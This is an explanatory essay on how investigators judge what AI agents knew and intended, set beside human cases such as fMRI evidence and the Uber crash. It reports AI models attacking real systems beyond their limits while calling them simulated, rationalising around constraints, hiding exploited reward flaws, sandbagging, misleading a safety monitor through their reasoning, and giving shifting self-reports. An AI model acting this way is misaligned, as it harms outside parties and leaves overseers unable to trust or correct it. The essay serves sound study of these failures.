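Anthropic's other tool, the template lens, looks for individual words instead of writing sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how its researchers built it. For each of about 12,700 common words, a Claude model writes short passages that lead naturally to that word but stop just before it. The researchers run the model under study on these passages and average its activations at the last token. The template for a word $w$ is

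$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation just before $w$, and $\mu$ is the average over all the passages. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations ordinarily vary, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to differences that are common anyway. Suppose that "perhaps" raises two independent numbers in the activation by 1 each, and that the first ordinarily has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Ignoring $\lambda$, the template gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1. An activation scores highly for "perhaps" if it points in the direction of this template.

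A high score means that the activation resembles those that usually come before the word, but it doesn't show that the model is thinking of the word. The researchers noticed that a few words scored highly on many texts where they seemed irrelevant. When they used the lens on the final layer to predict the model's next word, that word was among the ten highest-scoring words only 67% of the time.

In a less encouraging outside test, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave five open models prompts that could be completed only by using an unstated concept, such as "black hole". The template lens ranked the concept among its top ten for 21.7% of prompts on average, compared with 54.5% for the better version of their own method. Concepts of several tokens are harder to detect than words like "perhaps", so this doesn't measure how well the lens worked on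 Mythos 5, but it shows that the lens can miss a concept the model probably used.

### Doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down

Anthropic used the template lens to score words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The model wrote no such words, but their scores were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference may be real, but the control rate would account for about 70% of the elevated positions, so an investigator could not conclude from any one of them that Mythos 5 was having doubts at that moment.

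Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For instance, when Mythos 5 filled in a payment form that it called simulated, the description mentioned a real checkout page from the payment company Stripe.

The word "real" is weaker evidence than it seems. Mythos 5 could hardly describe a payment page as simulated without representing, in some form, the idea of a real one. The description may also contain the verbaliser's judgement instead of Mythos 5's. The verbaliser starts out as a copy of a Claude model and sees an activation without the conversation around it, so its position is much like that of the fresh copies that judged 79% of the tool outputs to be real. Any of them would know that Stripe is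 a real company. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that verbalisers often report their own knowledge in this way, and that existing tests of them can be passed by reading the conversation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think one activation gives a verbaliser little material for new inferences, but they call this speculation.

Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 reported that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". "Repeatedly" here means that at least ten tokens had such a signal in at least three of five attempts. Anthropic offers a benign reading, that the phrase may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

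The investigators asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not but carried on with its task, and 10 of these showed a stable signal of rationalisation. For this model, the investigators also checked answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and they found no reliable signal. This is the right comparison, but it may have been too small to mean much. Only 15 other answers to the question said the model would not proceed. If those were the comparison group and the true rate was also about 5%, there would still be a 48% chance of finding no signal in any of them.

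Anthropic called the internal results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The company gave them weight only because they agreed with the behavioural evidence, which alone would support nearly the same conclusion.

### Accurate reconstruction of a false description

A higher reconstruction score would not necessarily make the descriptions true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training only requires a description to identify an activation, which a false description can do. Suppose a verbaliser writes "the model doubts the simulation" whenever an activation concerns online payments. The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase back into an activation about payments. The pair would score well, but an investigator reading the description could wrongly conclude that the model had doubts.

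Researchers could test a description of a model's internal state by changing the relevant fact and checking whether both the description and the model respond. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the two responses differ in practice, so a claim that helps reconstruct the internal state may have little effect on the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

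More training may not reduce false claims either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained their autoencoders. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that confabulation grew during training on open models. They slowed the growth by scoring each description on how well it narrowed down the possible activations, instead of asking for a single reconstruction.

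### Audits of models with a planted secret

Nobody can check these readings against what Mythos 5 believed. The nearest substitute is a model trained to have a secret. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic judges that score responses during training. They first gave it fictional documents, including an invented academic paper, that described 52 such flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

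Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the objective. The unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the training data. Since the others had both, this result doesn't show how much access to the weights contributed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by repeating the audit with an AI agent as the investigator. The agent could question the model and use various tools, and it succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented flaws in reward models. With a natural language autoencoder but no training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

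Success also depended on choices that someone investigating a real incident would have to make without knowing the answer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced references to reward models, while one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. The agent did well without the autoencoder when it could search only the pre-training documents, because it soon found the fictional ones.

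The verbaliser started as a copy of the secretive model, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the secret. This does no harm in an audit of a standing tendency, because the model and the verbaliser learned that tendency from the same training. It is a serious problem when an auditor wants to know what the model was thinking at one moment, because the verbaliser might draw the secret from its own weights when the activation it is describing contained no sign of it.

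In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Behavioural tests failed because the deceptive models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes, simple detectors trained on activations, were more promising, but the first team had also trained the models to show other behaviours that interfered with the probes. Further training on a single correct demonstration recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception.

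A later benchmark in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares tools by giving an AI investigator 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six conversations. In four of the conversations, the investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural language autoencoder, which takes more compute. But the answer key came from the earlier study of natural language autoencoders, so the benchmark mainly measures whether the tools agree, and both could be wrong.

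### Chains of thought and answers about themselves

Even with these tools available, Anthropic places the most trust in a model's chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting the reason honestly.

A chain of thought can omit an obvious influence. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The reward did appear in the descriptions of the model's activations. When the researchers changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in those descriptions and fed the difference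 back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear on the public version of the model.

A chain of thought can also influence an action without accurately explaining it. Near the end of its incident, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. It always stopped when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The written reasoning therefore strongly affected whether the model stopped, even if the model had written it to excuse a decision already under way.

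Mythos 5's reasoning also misled another AI model, a monitor Anthropic tested that reads records of model behaviour and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, apparently because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half.

Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions varied with the wording and the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was framed as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must have been wrong or dishonest, but the answers alone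 don't show which.

Confessions are no easier to interpret. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 initially said it was authorised to attack the company. When the investigators asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no authority. The question raised a point the model had not considered during the attack, so its answer shows what it could work out when challenged. When Anthropic placed newer Claude models in the middle of these incidents, they admitted bias almost every time, even though other models had done the reasoning. They were assessing a record they had just read, and a model that confesses to its own actions may be doing the same.

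Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer activations to follow-up questions partly because a question prompts the model to put together clues that it may not have combined during the original run. The activations come from that run, although the description of them is produced later.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It used AI classifiers to find episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The share of such episodes fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it. The habit should have become more common if training had consistently rewarded it.

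The investigators also found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and the model responded by guessing passwords or inventing data. The model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure, but it did not identify a definitive root cause.

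Anthropic did find a decision that probably made the biased reasoning worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, which scored 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. The average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that the exercises could have reduced the biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused it.

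### Whether "knew" and "intended" have a definite meaning

Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A language model can state a fact without acting on it, or act on it without stating it, whereas we usually expect a person who knows a fact to be able to do both.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model given a passage with British spelling correctly predicted "colour" as the next word, but words naming the dialect hardly appeared among the concepts it was ready to put into words. They did appear when it was asked to name the dialect. The model used the information in both cases. Whether it "knew" the passage was British when it wrote "colour" depends on whether knowing something requires being ready to say it.

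Sometimes a model represents a fact that its answer doesn't reflect. Gong, Huang and Wang gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered both by saying that Noor was the youngest, but their lens showed a concept of contradiction between the statements only for the faulty puzzle. If the answer had caused harm, one investigator could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the model had noticed the problem, and another that the part producing the answer had not.

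Narrower questions are more useful. Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet when shown it in isolation. Soon after committing to its plan, it usually acknowledged a risk to real systems when asked. More evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did, while a flat statement that the host was real changed both. These findings don't settle whether it knew, but they rule out the July account, in which a sincere belief that the environment was simulated was enough to explain the attack.

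Some intentions are easier to establish. Mythos 5 certainly intended to publish the package, since it took more than a thousand actions to get around obstacles to publishing it. Harming outsiders does not seem to have been a goal in itself. When the model learned for certain that its route was real, it sometimes looked for a simulated one, which a model that wanted to cause harm would have had no reason to do. The internal research model also preferred to avoid the conflict. When the investigators let it abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of losing its original target.

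The timing of an internal reading can also matter. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a faulty calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Other tools showed that it had computed 491 before it used the calculator, which supports part of this account.

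Some actions may not involve a plan at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a well-practised behaviour can run without passing through the concepts a model can report. If training had given Mythos 5 a fixed habit of treating inconvenient evidence as simulated, it might never have represented the truth and decided to ignore it. An investigator could then search every activation for such a decision and find none, even though the habit had caused the attack.

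## Are human minds easier to judge?

People act from habit too, and someone who searched a person's brain for a decision to ignore the truth might also find nothing. Yet courts regularly decide what people knew and intended. Suppose a human employee of the garden furniture shop had sent the customer $140. After an hour of asking around, the manager would probably feel able to say whether it was an honest mistake, even though she couldn't read the employee's neurons or rerun the conversation.

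### What a brain scan measures

Researchers mostly observe activity in living human brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neurons' activity indirectly, through accompanying changes in blood oxygen averaged over small blocks of tissue. According to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*, a block of about one cubic millimetre holds one to two million neurons and other cells. fMRI is also too slow to detect the brief signals that neurons send each other.

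Better scanners probably won't solve the problem. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, explains that the main limits come from the brain's wiring. Some neurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them, and both kinds of activity can increase blood flow, so a region may look busy on a scan while its output falls. In some experiments, the blood response stayed strong even though the neurons had stopped firing. An engineer with this kind of evidence would know roughly how active a few million of a network's neurons were, but not whether they made the refund more or less likely.

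Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in AI Frontiers that an MRI scan can link brain areas to tasks but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. Amodei's wish for an MRI scan for AI therefore understates what researchers can already do with a network.

### From an active region to a thought

When a brain region that was active in frightened volunteers is also active in a new volunteer, researchers often conclude that the new volunteer is afraid. The psychologist Russell Poldrack calls this reverse inference. It is unreliable when other mental processes activate the same region. Fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* notes.

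Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, measured how much such an inference is worth. He chose a famous example, the idea that activity in Broca's area, a region towards the front of the left side of the brain, means that a person is using language. A database of published scans gave him 3,222 experimental comparisons:

| | Region active | Region not active |
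|---|---:|---:|
| Language tasks | 166 | 703 |
| Other tasks | 199 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Bayes' theorem turns these rates into a change in belief. If $L$ means that the person is using language and $A$ that the region is active, then

$$\frac{P(L\mid A)}{P(\neg L\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid L)}{P(A\mid \neg L)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)}$$

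The first fraction on the right is 19.1 divided by 8.5, or about 2.3. Someone who started with a 50% belief should move to 69%, and someone who started at 10% should move only to about 20%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong. A smaller search region raised the factor to 4.5, and a larger one reduced it to 1.7.

The engineer would make the same mistake if she found an active feature labelled "lost parcel" and concluded that the agent believed the parcel was lost. She can check this much more easily than Poldrack could, because she can count how often the feature is active on thousands of texts in which no parcel is missing. Poldrack had to rely on other people's published experiments, sorted into categories as broad as "language".

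### Brain scans in court

Companies have sold fMRI as a lie detector, but *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes three US cases in which the court refused to admit fMRI evidence. The method did not meet the standards for scientific evidence, which include a known error rate and general acceptance among scientists. Lying tends to activate part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but that part may also become active during questioning for unrelated reasons.

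Structural brain scans have had more influence, sometimes more than they deserved. *Under‐Interpretation of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment* (Frangi, Schincariol and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of Herbert Weinstein, who strangled his wife and threw her from a twelfth-floor window in Manhattan. His defence relied on a scan that showed a cyst in his brain. Nobody had tested his self-control or moral reasoning, and he had never been violent before despite the cyst.

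Frangi and colleagues still want courts to use brain scans, but more carefully. Psychiatrists who examine the same defendant often disagree about the diagnosis and even the symptoms, and a defendant can't fake a brain lesion. Under their rules, a scan counts only alongside independently observed symptoms, and the crime itself can't serve as the symptom. They also warn against dismissing brain abnormalities too readily. In an Italian case, a defendant had an intellectual disability, psychotic symptoms and several brain abnormalities, but the abnormalities were dismissed as normal variation in one interpretation of the scans.

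*From Neuroscience to Law* (Pernu and Elzein, 2020) argues that brain evidence is often redundant. A scan can show that part of a brain is unusual, but experts call it dysfunctional only because it goes with behaviour they already considered dysfunctional. In *Roper v Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The Court heard evidence that adolescents' prefrontal cortex is still developing, but relied mostly on social, psychological and common-sense evidence. People already knew that teenagers are more impulsive than adults, and since all behaviour depends on the brain, they could expect teenagers' brains to differ in some way.

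### The teacher with a brain tumour

The nearest human equivalent of an ablation is a case that the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. A 40-year-old American schoolteacher with no known history of sexual interest in children began collecting child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. He later went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes the tumour as egg-sized.

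After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges faded. He completed a treatment programme and went home. About a year later, his headaches returned and he secretly started collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back. The behaviour stopped after a second operation.

In this comparison the tumour corresponds to the ablation, because it damaged healthy tissue, and surgery reversed the damage. Two rounds of onset and recovery are much better evidence than one. The first recovery could have other explanations, since the man was facing the consequences of a conviction and had been through treatment. The relapse is harder to explain in other ways, because it began before the scan that revealed the regrowth. The tumour therefore passes the but-for test about as well as anything in a human brain could.

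The case doesn't show where the urges came from. "It's possible the tumor released some pre-existing urges," Burns told CBS News, and *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* raises the same possibility. The damaged tissue may have been suppressing those urges, just as some components of a network suppress an action.

Nobody could have predicted the crime from the position of the damage either. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* found only 19 suitable published cases of paedophilia following a brain disorder. *Acquired Pedophilia* lists damage in a dozen or so different regions, perhaps belonging to one network, and describes the mechanism as unknown. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* examined 47 patients whose aggression followed broadly similar injuries. Criminal behaviour was reported for 25 of them but not for the other 22.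 Pernu and Elzein also describe a violent man who shot himself through the front of the brain with a crossbow and became docile and cheerful.

Many people feel that the tumour excuses the teacher. Pernu and Elzein attribute this feeling to the tumour being a foreign object with clear edges, and to the sudden change in the man's behaviour when it appeared. They acknowledge that someone could also regard the tumour as part of him while it was there. A physical cause can't be enough to excuse an action, because every action has a cause in the brain, just as everything a model does has one in its weights.

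Pernu and Elzein write at one point that the neurological evidence led to an acquittal, but the teacher was convicted before the scan. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* says that courts commonly hold such patients responsible because they still understand that what they are doing is wrong. It also says that their loss of self-control is a large part of the explanation. How to weigh understanding against self-control is a legal and moral choice, and a third operation with the same result would not have helped anyone make it.

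### People's explanations of their own choices

The manager would naturally ask the employee why she sent the money. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that sincere answers to such questions can be wrong. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about qualities of the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

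Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described guessed much the same reasons as participants gave for their own behaviour. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by asking what would normally cause it, as an observer would. On this view, the employee who says she thought the parcel was lost may be giving the most plausible reason for a refund rather than remembering her own.

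In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they usually justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

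The participants made quick choices between similar options, with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to how people report a plan they spent a week preparing. But the experiments do show that someone can give a false explanation without any sense of making it up, so a person who seems honest may still be wrong. Models' accounts of themselves fail in some of the same ways.

### How courts infer intent

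Courts have never relied on examining the mind directly. In 1885, the English judge Lord Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though it is difficult to prove. Under England's Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury doesn't have to conclude that a defendant intended a result just because it was the natural and probable one. The jury must draw its inferences from all the evidence.

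Much of that evidence is about what the person did on other occasions. Frangi and colleagues describe the trial of Gianfranco Stevanin, an Italian serial killer who had a frontal lobe injury from a car accident. His lawyer argued that he began violent sex with his victims' consent and could not stop himself when they started to suffocate. A court initially accepted that he was insane. The prosecutor then showed that Stevanin had had the same kind of sex with his girlfriend and had always stopped in time, and he eventually received a life sentence. His behavior with his girlfriend was strong evidence that he could control himself, and better evidence than the scan. Frangi and colleagues call it incontrovertible proof, which overstates it because the occasions differed in other ways.

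The manager would reason similarly about her employee. She would check whether the employee had refunded other late parcels, whether the employee had opened the tracking page first, and whether good ratings earned the employee a bonus. If the employee had deleted the tracking record afterwards, the manager would suspect that the employee had known the parcel was on its way.

That last inference depends on a psychology that the manager and the employee share. The manager knows from her own life why people hide things. She also knows that the employee wants money and would rather keep her job, so she needs little proof of a motive once there is a bonus. The employee is also still available afterward, so the manager can question her, compare her answers with what she told a colleague, and hold her to them later. A court can also detain a person and punish her for lying under oath, which gives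 her a reason to be careful about what she says.

### What rerunning a model can replace

When the agent is a model, an investigator can replace some of this evidence with reruns. Stevanin's prosecutor had to find an occasion that resembled the killings, whereas a model's developer can create hundreds of occasions identical except for one sentence, such as the five-star note. Reruns therefore provide better evidence about a model's dispositions than most biographies provide about a person's, provided someone has kept the weights and the log.

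Copying also has one advantage over cross-examination, because an investigator can put each question to a fresh copy that hasn't been given any of the others, whereas a human witness remembers earlier questions and can prepare for the next one. But answering badly has no consequences for a copy, since it faces no penalty for perjury and its answers don't bind the copies that later deal with customers.

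Shared psychology is much harder to replace. Models learn from human writing, so the reasons they give sound familiar, but the causes of their behaviour may be unfamiliar, as when Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results. An employee who admitted that a target was real and then attacked it would have revealed her state of mind, but Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its actions.

It is also harder to attribute a motive to a model than to a person. A bonus explains why an employee would pursue five-star ratings, because we already know that she wants money. We have no comparable knowledge that a model wants ratings. Training may have given it a tendency to pursue them, but the investigator would have to demonstrate that tendency across many situations before citing it as the motive in this one. She would also have to specify what has the motive, since the same weights may be serving thousands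 of other shops at that moment and the developer may replace them next month.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Being able to look inside ought to make up for some of these gaps. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far it does on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers already understand completely. Other researchers had photographed its circuits and built a simulation detailed enough to run real games, so Jonas and Kording could see the state of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) at every moment. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

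The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. No transistor was specialised for a game. Each did a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game needed while starting up and another didn't. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from these results that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

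Other methods also produced results that were easy to over-interpret. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly identified some connections and missed others. A statistical summary of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but didn't explain how the chip processes information. None of the analyses produced the description an electrical engineering student would give, of a machine that fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to be added and stores the result.

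So complete access was not enough, at least with these methods. People do understand the chip, so the study doesn't show that such systems are beyond understanding. Jonas and Kording blame part of the failure on the games, which use many functions at once, and suggest that experiments isolating a single function would have worked better. Interpretability researchers can often design such experiments. One example is swapping Texas for California in a sentence about state capitals, which succeeded because the researchers already had a specific hypothesis about the steps involved.

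Even a perfect account of the chip would leave out the rule that makes barrels roll down the ramps in *Donkey Kong*, because that rule is in the game's program, which the chip reads from a cartridge. Similarly, an agent acts on notes and instructions that are not in its weights.

### Whether to ask more of machines

Human minds are also hard to inspect, and Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects a woman's job application can deny that her sex played any part, and may believe it. Nobody can find out what he would have done with the same application from a man. But an investigator can give a hiring algorithm both versions and compare the results, and can also examine which data the developer used and what the developer trained the algorithm to predict.

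Researchers have run a version of this test on people. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The study established discrimination across many employers, but couldn't show which of them had discriminated against a particular applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the advantage of algorithms depends on record-keeping. If a company discards its training data or refuses access to the model, judging the model is no easier for an outsider than judging the manager.

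Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard that they don't apply to people, perhaps because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. We usually accept an official's stated reasons for refusing a loan without asking how her brain produced the decision. If a machine can give the same kind of reasons, Zerilli and colleagues see no general case for also demanding an account of its inner workings.

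The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing that some situations justify a higher standard. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, an explanation in terms of reasons won't reveal the fault, and people need to know how the machine was designed. Suppose the shop's software had attached another customer's tracking record to the refund request. "The agent thought the parcel was lost" would be true, and it would be an acceptable explanation if an employee had made the mistake, but it wouldn't help anyone find the fault in the software.

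Giving reasons can also change how people behave later. An employee who tells her manager that she refunds only lost parcels has set herself a rule, and will probably check the tracking page next time to avoid looking inconsistent. Her explanation becomes more reliable partly because she tries to follow it. The same explanation from a model won't carry over to the next conversation unless someone adds it to the agent's notes, and the developer would still have to test whether the note has any effect.

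These arguments support a double standard for some purposes and not for others. A customer who wants to know why she didn't get a refund can reasonably expect the same sort of answer from an AI agent as from an employee. A developer that has to prevent the next mistake needs more, because a fault in a model can recur in every shop that uses it, while an employee's bad habit mostly affects only her own work. It's also fairer to ask more of the developer, which can rerun its model, than of the employee, who has a right to keep her thoughts private and can't be copied for an experiment.

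## What evidence would support a finding of responsibility

A developer can rerun its model only if someone has kept the right records, and it needs to know what it is trying to prove. A finding about who was responsible for the $140 refund depends on several separate claims. For example, the manager doesn't need to know what triggered the refund to prove that the agent sent it.

### Six claims and their evidence

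| Claim | What would support it | What would undercut it | Inspecting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system did it | Matching logs from the agent and the payment company, and proof of which model was running | Someone could have edited the log, or other software changed the output | Beside the point, except to identify the model |
| A particular input triggered it | The action becomes much rarer in reruns without that input | An unrelated edit has the same effect | Helpful for suggesting triggers to test |
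| The behaviour is a stable disposition | The action recurs in many reruns, in varied situations and in ordinary use | It depends on one wording, or appears only in tests | Helpful if the model may recognise tests |
| The model had the relevant information and disregarded it | The model received the information, could interpret it, and acted the same way when it was clearer | The information never reached the model, or a correction stopped the action | Helpful, but weak evidence alone |
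| Training or deployment choices produced it | Changing the training or the settings makes the action rarer | Versions without the suspected choice behave the same way | Helpful for training, beside the point for deployment |
| Someone could have foreseen or prevented it | Earlier incidents, complaints or test results, and a safeguard that would have worked | Nobody had seen anything similar, or the accused party had no control over the risk | Beside the point |

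None of these claims strictly requires inspecting the weights, but much of the evidence comes from reruns, so someone has to be able to run the model. Investigators need to examine the model's internals only when the claim is about an internal computation, such as a claim that the refund depended on a representation of a lost parcel. Such a claim should also hold under other defensible analyses, which Mahale's "filable" criterion tests.

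The agent can't edit the payment company's record, so that record is better evidence than the agent's own log that the refund went out. But a detailed record of an action may not show who was behind it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

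An investigator should rerun the agent without the five-star note, and then with a different sentence removed instead, in case any change to the text would have reduced the refunds. Sometimes the most likely trigger is a fault in the surrounding software. In the incident that Anthropic examined only briefly, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outside party's system. Rerunning the model with a working command would test whether the faulty one was a but-for cause of the break-in. Anthropic did not report such a test.

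A stable disposition is harder to establish than a trigger, because reruns from one point show only what the model does from there. Anthropic therefore built new simulated exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's rate was only 1% in the AI Security Institute's challenges, but these counted different acts in a different setting. Both figures could be right, so a claim about a disposition has to specify the situations it covers.

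Reruns can also miss rare behaviour. If the shop's agent issues no unwarranted refunds in 300 reruns, the true rate could still be 1%, since an agent with that rate would issue none in 300 reruns about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At a 1% rate, a shop with 10,000 late parcels a year would send about 100 unwarranted refunds.

An investigator who thinks the agent disregarded the tracking status must first show that the status was in the text it read. If the agent never opened the tracking page, it may have been careless, but it didn't disregard the status. If the status was there, the investigator can test whether making it more prominent stops the refunds. Activation readings could add only weak support, as in the Mythos 5 investigation.

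Evidence about foresight comes mainly from documents. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in the reports it publishes with its models, which suggests that it could have foreseen some trouble. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. A defendant might cite that gap to argue that the problem was new, and a claimant might cite it to argue that the testing was careless. Whether the incidents could have been prevented is easier to judge, since Anthropic itself believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

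### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's recorded data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm.

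Investigators could identify these faults without explaining why the software first classified her as a vehicle. Discarding her positions and delaying the braking were both design decisions that an engineer could change. When Uber later ran revised software on the recorded sensor data, the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

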